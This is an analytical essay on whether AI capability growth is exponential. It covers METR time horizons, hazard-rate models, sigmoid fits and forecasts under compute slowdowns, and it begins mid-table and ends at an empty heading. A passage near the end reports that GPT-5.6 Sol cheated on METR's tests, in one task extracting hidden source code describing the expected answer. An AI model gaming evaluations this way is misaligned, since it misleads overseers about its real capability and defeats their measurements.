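| 5 | 0.25% | 99.75% | 277 | 8.1 | 78% |

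Accuracy per step appears to be stalling, but the number of steps doubles every year. The logarithm of the number of steps, which behaves like the ECI, rises in a straight line. The score on a task of fixed length stays near zero, rises sharply and then flattens, so an observer who saw only that benchmark might report a breakthrough in year 2 and a slowdown in year 5.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this model to argue that short benchmarks understate the benefit of further scaling. They say that task length grows "hyperbolically" with accuracy, meaning it goes to infinity as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Length would also grow hyperbolically over time if accuracy rose by a fixed number of percentage points a year until it reached 100. For length to grow exponentially, the gains in accuracy have to keep shrinking, as they do in the table.

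This model requires a surprisingly large exponent. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, METR's horizon doubled about 2.5 times a year, while frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings. If longer tasks have proportionally more steps, the error rate must have fallen as a power of compute with an exponent of about 1.1. Including a threefold yearly gain from algorithms lowers the exponent to 0.63, which is still several times the 0.05 to 0.15 that researchers find for language-model loss. The model explains why a power law in error becomes a power law in task length, but it does not let us predict horizons from the loss exponent. Loss averages over every word of a text, and most words have no bearing on whether an agent finishes its task. Developers also train agents directly to complete tasks.

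Some direct evidence supports a power law between compute and horizon. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes in two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

This growth would stop if the error rate had a floor. For example, if ambiguous instructions made 0.1 per cent of steps fail however much compute a developer used, the 50% length could never exceed 693 steps. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can get past this limit, but the formula does not apply to such an agent because it assumes that a single error ruins the task.

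### Whether failures are constant and independent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the same assumption with human minutes in place of steps: an agent has a constant chance of failing, called the hazard rate, in each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so 50% becomes 25%. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of the 50% horizon.

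Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. But the measured 80% horizons are between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizons, which is shorter than the curve predicts. The human results fit the curve even less well. The human testers succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. A constant hazard would give a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours. Ord gives 6.25% because he halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, when he should square it.

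In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. The researcher Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where S is the chance of success and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below one and rises if k is above one. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents, with every model below one, and 0.37 for people. One reading is that an agent which has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail.

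Differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. Overall success is 58 per cent on one-hour tasks and 45 per cent on two-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard fitted to the one-hour rate would give 34 per cent at two hours. The hazard is constant within each task, but successes on longer tasks come mostly from the easier group. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original essay.

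Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length, however precise, cannot show how the hazard changes within a task, but that repeated runs of the same task can help. Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a task of length t is as likely as succeeding once on tasks of length 2t, even when difficulty varies between tasks. If double successes are more common than that, the hazard rises within tasks. In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, the five most capable models all showed a rising hazard when Zhao compared runs from separate batches.

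This result is tentative. In the newer release, three of five such models showed a rising hazard, and none of ten did when Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only the tasks METR had timed directly with people. The method also assumes that tasks of different lengths are equally varied in difficulty. The pattern might mean only that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time.

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption in an experiment that required almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns.

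Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with ones that contained a set share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, so the length of the conversation lowered it somewhat. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. This effect, which they call self-conditioning, also occurred in larger models, but not in models that reason before they answer. In a related test of how many steps a model could execute in a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed at four.

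Constant failure rates do describe some tasks well. A constant failure rate per step makes success decline geometrically with task length. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), this curve fit best of the three tested in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held up until a critical length and then collapsed.

The shape of growth over time does not depend much on who is right. Suppose the probability of success on a task of length t is exp(−At^k), and A is proportional to compute to the power −α. The 50% horizon is then (ln 2/A)^(1/k), which grows as compute to the power α/k. A different k changes this exponent, but exponential growth in compute still gives exponential growth in the horizon. According to Ord, k has changed little as models improved, so horizons at every success rate should grow at about the same pace.

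The choice of curve matters much more at high reliability. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon under the Weibull is only a twentieth as long as under METR's.

### Economic value as the measure

Sam Altman's rule that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources comes from his 2025 essay *Three Observations*, which adds that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". Take first the weaker case, in which value is merely exponential in intelligence. With I = ln C and value V = e^(kI),

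V = e^(k ln C) = C^k.

The logarithm in one claim cancels the exponential in the other, so intelligence drops out and value follows a power law in compute, proportional to C^k. If compute grows fourfold a year and k is 1.5, value grows eightfold a year. Someone who instead defined intelligence as C^k could describe the same facts by saying that value is proportional to intelligence.

The claim that value is super-exponential in intelligence would be much stronger. If V = e^(I²), for example, value is C^(ln C), and its exponent keeps rising with compute. If compute is measured relative to its starting level and grows fourfold a year, value would rise about 7-fold in the first year, 320-fold in the second and 15,000-fold in the third. Other super-exponential functions rise more gently, but all of them require the percentage gain in value from one per cent more compute to keep increasing. One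 can test this using data on money and compute, without measuring intelligence.

Altman's remaining observation, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, almost entirely avoids the problem of scale. It needs only an ordinal scale of capability, because one has to judge whether two models are equally good, but not how much better a third is. Cost is measured on a ratio scale, so an exponential fall in the cost of a fixed level of capability is meaningful. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency have the same advantage, since they track the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

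Revenue is also a ratio scale, and plotting it against the ECI shows how much revenue rises with each point on the index. If the index rises at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year and a company's revenue triples every year, then revenue doubles every 8.8 points. The plot is a straight line on a logarithmic revenue axis, but this is weak evidence that value is exponential in capability, because any quantity that grows exponentially over the same years would give such a line, including revenue that came from a larger sales force. Comparing models on sale at the same time, with different scores and different prices, would be better evidence.

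Revenue also differs from value to customers. If the price of a service falls tenfold in a year, its use has to rise more than tenfold for revenue to grow. Customers may gain a great deal while the seller earns less, particularly when several companies offer similar models.

### Whether any scale is privileged

The best argument for treating progress as exponential is that several measures with natural units change exponentially together. Error per step, the odds of a correct answer and the length of tasks are at least approximately power laws of one another, and so is value if it is exponential in intelligence. When one of them changes exponentially, so do the rest, and their logarithms change linearly.

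Time horizon is also fairly robust to the choice of people whose completion times are used to measure task length. If METR's testers had worked twice as fast on every task, all the horizons would have been half as long, but their growth rate would have been the same. If faster testers had a growing advantage on longer tasks, so that their time was the slower testers' time to the power 0.8, horizons would still grow exponentially, at 0.8 times the rate.

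But when a measure keeps doubling, each doubling adds as much as the entire previous total. In minutes, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 60 times GPT-4's entire time horizon. Few people who used both models would say that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by 60 times as much as GPT-4 improved on no model at all. Equal steps on the ECI match ordinary impressions better. Working time arguably exaggerates differences in difficulty, because a moderately harder problem can take a person ten times as long.

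The index also draws on more, and more varied, tests, and a commenter on the forum post *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that this makes it the better measure of general capability. METR's tasks come mainly from software, and all of them can be scored automatically. Ord notes that outside software, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, since AI systems fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve in moments and quickly finish rote mathematics that would take people a very long time.

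The ECI compresses each model into one number, which hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models, for example, do better than their overall scores predict on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which can distort the score.

The practical question often determines which of these scales to use, though nothing in the data makes any one of them the true scale. Someone who wants to know how long a project an agent can handle needs task length, which has grown exponentially for the tasks METR uses. An investor needs revenue, which depends on prices and competition as well as capability. For an operator who cannot tolerate failures, the error rate matters most. An agent that starts with a 1 per cent error rate per step and halves it every year would have a 50 per cent chance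 of completing a 100-step task after about six months, but a 99 per cent chance only after 6.6 years.

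## Whether the measured trend in AI capability is exponential

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time. Its doubling time would stay constant under exponential growth, lengthen under polynomial growth, and shorten under hyperbolic growth. The record from 2019 to early 2026 fits a constant or shortening doubling time much better than a lengthening one. Since then, models have come so close to the limit of METR's tasks that the measurements are weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

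### METR's original fit

METR used 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, 97 took one minute to 30 hours, and seven were research problems rated at eight hours each. Skilled professionals made over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The 50% horizon of frontier models rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025.

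METR then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date, which amounts to fitting an exponential. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR has more confidence in this slope than in any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, so an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together but changes the slope much less. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that errors in the human times also affect the slope less than the horizons. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. He could not test whether METR's stronger testers worked on the harder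 tasks, a bias that might matter more. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and true growth is faster than measured.

The trend also held on other kinds of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The doubling times differ probably partly because annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems take. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with a changing environment, but improved on them at a similar pace.

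According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), the main text of METR's paper compares the exponential only with a linear and a hyperbolic curve, and the exponential fits substantially better than either. An appendix discusses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, and places its inflection point far in the future.

### How a polynomial can pass for an exponential

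None of these comparisons includes a polynomial of high degree, which can be very hard to tell from an exponential. Suppose the horizon starts at two seconds in early 2019 and doubles 13 times in seven years, or about every 6.5 months. It reaches 4.6 hours in early 2026, close to what METR measured. A polynomial of the form 2(1 + t/a)^p seconds can match both endpoints, where t is the number of years since early 2019 and a is the number of years before then that growth began. It matches them with p = 13 and a = 7, or with p = 50 and a of about 35.

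| Early in | Exponential | Polynomial, degree 50 | Polynomial, degree 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 2022 | 1.6 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 2026 | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 2029 | 216 hours | 138 hours | 57 hours |
| 2033 | 37,000 hours | 9,400 hours | 890 hours |

Between 2019 and 2026, the degree-50 polynomial is never more than 22 per cent above the exponential. METR (2026) put the usual error in time-horizon measurements at a factor of about two in each direction, so no single measurement could distinguish the two curves. By 2033 the exponential is four times as high as the polynomial.

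Even the degree-13 polynomial stays within a factor of 2.2 of the exponential until 2026, but its doubling time distinguishes it, lengthening from 4.5 months in 2019 to 9 months in 2026. The degree-50 polynomial's doubling time lengthens only from 5.9 to 7.1 months. A quadratic can be ruled out, because to grow as much in seven years it would have to double for the first time in 12 days, and its next doubling after 2026 would take almost three years.

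The data can therefore rule out low-degree polynomial growth, such as quadratic or cubic, but not polynomials of very high degree, which behave almost like exponentials for years after the data end.

### Doubling times since 2019

In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the trend from three starting dates. The table gives the doubling times in days from METR (2026), with 95 per cent intervals where METR reported them. The new figure for the trend starting in 2019 uses the old estimates for models released before 2023.

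| Trend starts in | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Doubling times get longer under polynomial growth of any degree, so shortening doubling times count against it. Taken at face value, they also count against an exponential with a single rate, and suggest either a switch to a faster exponential or a growth rate that keeps rising.

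Later estimates mostly support a faster exponential. Poleg, who tracks METR's results file, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days (4.2 months) since 2023, with data up to April 2026. The second figure has barely changed since January, although METR lowered its estimates for recent models over that time. If growth had been accelerating strongly since 2023, the newest models should have shortened that doubling time more.

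The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the tasks. The new suite lowered the estimate for the original GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes. The old estimates imply a doubling about every 203 days from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and every 188 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is hardly any acceleration. With the new estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5, the same calculation gives 222 and 148 days. This comparison is crude because it uses only three models, and METR's fits to all the leading models show a speed-up on both suites. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but it considers the new suite better overall.

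The choice of starting date adds uncertainty. An analyst who starts the trend at a run of strong models will tend to find fast growth, even if the run was partly luck. METR originally put little weight on its 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven frontier models. The three windows also overlap, so they are not three independent tests. Separate figures for each year show a milder change. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August, compared with 210 days historically.

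Some of the speed-up may also come from the scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models were at the bottom of this easy range in 2023 and moved through it during 2024, so a steady gain in ability would have looked like a burst of growth.

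But growth stayed fast after models left that range. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling about every three and a half months. Even the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, five hours, would mean a doubling about every five months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and they point out that the horizons are calculated without release dates, so the method does not assume the trend.

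The curves that fit this record lead to very different forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data: linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating. "Linear" means a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it is the exponential case, and "quadratic" is faster than exponential. All four fit equally well, but the linear curve reaches a horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, and the quadratic curve between July 2028 and March 2032. These data cover only about three years because METR did not measure any model from before 2023 on the new suite. The longer record narrows the choice of curve somewhat.

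### A sigmoid fitted to the same models

Ge and colleagues argue that the data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid,

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂).

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the ECI's formula, h the horizon, d the release date and γ the ceiling. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. On this fit, the horizon grew by more minutes each month until that date and would grow by fewer each month after it. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so with horizons in minutes, the typical error is about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential.

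This is not decisive, because the two curves were fitted using different measures of error. Ge and colleagues chose their sigmoid to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR's line minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. If a curve puts GPT-2 at 200 seconds instead of two, it is off by only 3.3 minutes, or 11 when squared. If it overestimates GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10 per cent, it is off by 17 minutes, or about 300 when squared. The second error therefore counts 27 times as much as the first when errors are measured in minutes, but on the logarithmic scale the first counts over 2,000 times as much as the second, because it is a hundredfold error.

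A curve fitted to time horizons in minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models. On METR's old task suite, the horizon rose by 38 minutes in the 51 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, by 44 minutes in the next 113 days to GPT-5, and by 35 minutes in the 104 days after that. The gain per month fell by about half, a slowdown that a sigmoid can fit but an exponential can't. However, METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so the slowdown could easily be noise.

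The logarithmic scale suits these data better. If every horizon is uncertain by a factor of two, the uncertainty in minutes is far larger for the newest models than for the oldest, so minimizing squared errors in minutes gives the most weight to the least precise measurements. However, a logarithmic fit gives models from 2019 and 2020 as much influence on the curve as recent ones, so if the trend changed in 2025, the fit would be slow to show it.

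### Sigmoids multiplied together

The sigmoid comes with a theory of why growth might have looked exponential until now. Ge and colleagues suppose that capability is a product of separate technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning).

"Base" is what a model can do without explicit reasoning, and "reasoning" is the gains from training it to reason, which began with o1. When one technology flattens, the next can keep the product growing. In the fit, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. Without another breakthrough, the horizon would then level off.

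They prove a general result for a simplified case, in which k identical sigmoids have evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2.

Before the first inflection, f grows almost exactly as e^(kx). After the last inflection, f is between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. Between those two points, f keeps rising by large factors, and one could easily mistake a short stretch of it for an exponential.

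However, the growth rate falls during that middle phase. A sigmoid grows at a rate close to one well before its inflection and close to zero well after it, so the growth rate of the product is roughly the number of technologies that have yet to flatten. With five technologies, the rate drops from 5 to 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the doubling time becomes five times as long. METR found that doubling times stayed the same or shortened. To match this, later technologies would have to improve faster than earlier ones. The two-part model allows for that because its two curves can have different slopes, but the theorem does not explain why it should happen.

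The evidence for the two-part model is also weak. Its mean squared error is 204, compared with 340 for the exponential, but it has more parameters. A variant that uses exponentials for both parts has an error of 2,875, even though it can match METR's plain exponential arbitrarily closely if its reasoning term is made negligible. It does worse only because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success on individual tasks and then scored it on squared errors in minutes. They acknowledge that this makes the comparisons unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They consider continued exponential growth plausible too, and say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are.

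### The sigmoid against later models

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the ceiling of Ge and colleagues' curve is twice its value there. On the old suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The curve must therefore have been at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, so its ceiling is about three and a half hours.

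Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling, with 289 minutes on the old suite, although its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes extends below it. Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 12 hours, and an interval of 5 to 66 hours, on the new suite, which gives higher values for recent models. The new suite raised GPT-5's estimate by 55 per cent, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it to about five and a half hours. Opus 4.6's estimate is still more than twice the adjusted ceiling, and Claude Mythos Preview's, at 16 hours or more, is about three times the ceiling, so the single sigmoid has failed as a forecast.

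METR's original exponential trend also gave too low a forecast. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes and doubling every 207 days gives just under four hours in February 2026, or under six hours after the same adjustment.

These models don't show whether the two-part curve is correct, because it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and only then flattens. Testing it requires reliable measurements from the second half of 2026, but by then METR's tasks were mostly too easy for the models.

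### At the limit of the task suite

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR had also measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest. For horizons near 16 hours, the uncertainty interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. A lower bound such as "at least 16 hours" is compatible with a slowdown, steady exponential growth or an acceleration.

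Cheating has made the problem worse. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted such attempts, and that METR considers none of these values reliable. The range spans 4.6 doublings, or more than a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

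METR published new measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these measurements as getting harder to make. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau from the middle of 2026, at least for tasks that a program can check.

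Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in ability at one date, and several rounds of testing would be needed to learn whether the gap is closing and along what curve.

Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does not depend on human working times, suggests that capability growth at the company has accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports that the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A steeper line on such an index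 implies a shorter doubling time for the horizon. But one change of slope does not show whether growth has become a faster exponential or will keep accelerating, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its main conclusions.

Records of AI use inside companies suggest slower growth. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark them. His evidence covers only a few months, and it may understate progress if employees hand over harder work as models improve, since success rates then rise more slowly than ability. It is still a serious reason not to extend METR's exponential to research work in general,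 because the horizon can double every four months on automatically scored tasks while growing much more slowly on the work companies need done.

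## What a slowdown in compute would do to the trend

METR's time horizon and the compute behind AI models have both grown exponentially since 2019, so the two trends alone can't show how much the horizon depends on compute. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modelled the link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

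### From two steady trends to a power law

The first of the model's two equations makes the horizon Y depend on effective compute, which is training compute C times an algorithmic multiplier A:

Y = F(AC).

F can be any smooth function, so the equation does not assume a power law. The second describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ.

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ measures how strongly progress responds to it. This is the feedback equation from the discussion of Kurzweil, with φ = 1 − β and E^λ as the resources. The larger β is, the faster improvements get harder to find.

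Write g with a subscript for the growth rate of each quantity. Effective compute grows at g_C + g_A, and the horizon grows at that rate times the local scaling exponent of F, written ε:

g_Y = ε(g_C + g_A).

When resources grow steadily, the feedback equation settles at their growth rate divided by 1 − φ. Here E^λ grows at λg_E and 1 − φ is β, so

g_A = (λ/β)g_E.

Any departure from that rate halves each time E^λ doubles, where E is experimental compute. If λ = 1 and experimental compute grows fourfold a year, each halving takes six months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ignore this transition.

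They also assume that training and experiments take fixed shares of a developer's research compute. Both then grow at the same rate g, and

g_Y = ε(1 + λ/β)g.

If the horizon and compute have each grown at a constant rate, ε must have been constant as well. Only a power law has the same scaling exponent at every level of input, so F is a power law, Y ∝ (AC)^ε.

The conclusion depends on the second equation as much as on the data. If algorithms had sped up for an unrelated reason while ε fell, the horizon could have grown just as steadily. The premise of a constant growth rate is also weaker now because METR's doubling times have shortened since 2023.

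The most debatable assumption is that research labour is not the bottleneck. Labour does not appear in the second equation, so extra researchers, human or artificial, would add nothing without extra compute for their experiments. This assumption rules out AI systems improving their own algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge this and defend the assumption as plausible and convenient.

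An appendix adds human labour to the model, using estimates for OpenAI in which labour has a weight of 0.67 in algorithmic research and compute 0.33, λ/β is 0.95, and staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. If algorithms instead improved 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, halving the growth rate of compute, from fourfold to twofold a year, would slow horizon growth by only 26 per cent.

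Effective compute is a simplification because it treats algorithmic progress as a single multiplier. In *GATE* (2025), its economic model of AI automation, Epoch AI acknowledges that this misses improvements whose value varies with scale. Scale-dependent gains like the transformer's would make slower compute growth more damaging than a single multiplier implies.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

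Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. The models within each family share the same algorithms, so if the law holds, plotting the horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line with slope ε.

They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR normally does. Elsewhere they inferred horizons from benchmark scores, using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). When only an overall score is available, the method is to assume a typical slope for the curve of success against task length and find the horizon that would produce that score. METR warns of large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length.

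This gave 30 data points. Each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, but all of them shared one slope. The shared slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation left after the starting levels (an R² of 0.906). The points flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model short of data for its size. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker therefore replaced each model's compute with the amount that, according to the Chinchilla formula, a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same loss. This raised R² to 0.949.

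The estimated exponent is about 0.454. With algorithms held fixed, doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by 37 per cent, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute. Returns diminish, but much more mildly than for language-model loss.

Combined with METR's trend and data on training compute, the exponent implies that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. That is close to the usual estimates, but the 95 per cent interval in the appendix runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so the agreement may be partly luck.

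The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and many of the 30 points are the same models on different benchmarks. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker do not consider the test decisive, partly because some flattening remains after the adjustment. When they let the exponent fall as a power of compute, R² rose again, to 0.972. That curve is far more pessimistic, because its exponent shrinks exponentially when compute grows exponentially. If the curve held indefinitely, the horizon would approach a ceiling no matter how much compute developers used. There are too few data to tell whether such a ceiling exists.

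### Slower compute and flat compute

Suppose experimental and training compute both stop growing. In the long run, algorithms then improve as t^(1/β), as they do with constant resources in Kurzweil's model, and the horizon grows as t^(ε/β), or t^(0.454/β). This growth is "merely polynomial" because compute is flat, while the returns are the same as before.

The next table shows the model's predictions after a change in compute growth, with λ/β set to 0.95 and λ set to 1. Before the change, compute grows fourfold a year, so the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, which matches METR's original trend.

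| Years after the change | Compute still grows fourfold a year | Compute doubles every year | Compute stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 times the starting horizon | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 460 | 29 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 214,000 | 620 | 3.2 |

If compute doubled only once a year, it would grow at half its previous rate. The horizon would still grow exponentially, but its doubling time would lengthen towards 13.6 months. Growth would be somewhat faster than that in the first year because algorithmic progress would take time to slow down.

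With flat compute, the horizon grows roughly as t^0.43, which is slower than linear. The first doubling takes 2.9 years, the second another 14 and the third another 72. These figures are sensitive to λ, because the ratio λ/β does not determine β. If λ is 0.5 and the ratio stays the same, the horizon grows roughly as t^0.86 and reaches 6 times its starting value after ten years, instead of 3.2 times.

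Flat compute is a severe assumption, because a developer with a constant budget can still rent more computing power each year as chips improve. If price-performance rises 1.5-fold a year, the horizon keeps growing exponentially and doubles about every 23 months. If compute instead grows linearly, because a developer adds the same capacity every year, the horizon grows roughly as t^1.3.

In the version with human researchers, if compute stayed flat but the staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the horizon would still grow exponentially, doubling about every five years. Growth would be polynomial only if research labour levelled off too, and AI systems that replaced researchers could keep that labour growing.

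A developer could also reduce the effect of a slowdown for a time by moving compute from experiments to training. In one calculation, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that training takes a tenth of research compute. Raising that share to a half would multiply training compute by five and the horizon by about 2.1, but leave 44 per cent less compute for experiments. The developer could do this only once, and its algorithms would improve more slowly afterwards.

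### The forecasts

To get dates from the model, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated OpenAI's spending on research compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and data from Epoch AI, and converted the dollars into computing operations. For the years to 2030 they used OpenAI's own projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. After 2030 they assumed that compute would keep growing at its rate from 2029 to 2030. Under these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

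With the slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success, one-month tasks come seven years later than on the trend. One-week tasks at 50 per cent success are delayed by two years, or by seven if the scaling exponent falls with compute, as in the curved fit. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker call the scenario primarily illustrative.

The delays get longer for more distant milestones. If horizon growth drops to a fraction f of its old rate, a milestone that the old trend would have reached d years after the slowdown now takes d/f years, so the delay is d(1/f − 1). A shift from 2029 to 2033 with a slowdown around 2028 implies that f is between about a fifth and a third.

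The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so it lags by 1.1 to 1.5 years on METR's original trend. With f = 0.3, this lag adds 2.6 to 3.4 years to the delay, which accounts for most of the difference between four years and seven.

The starting point is higher than it was in November 2025. In its March 2026 evaluation, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. If a month of work is about 170 hours, a one-month horizon is 3.4 doublings away, and even at the old pace of one doubling every 207 days, models would reach it in early 2028. At 50 per cent success, they would therefore reach it at about the time the slowdown begins, so the slowdown would cause little delay. The delay would be longer at 80 per cent success, where models have further to go. The calculation also relies on a single measurement at the edge of the range METR can measure.

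### Spending plans in 2026

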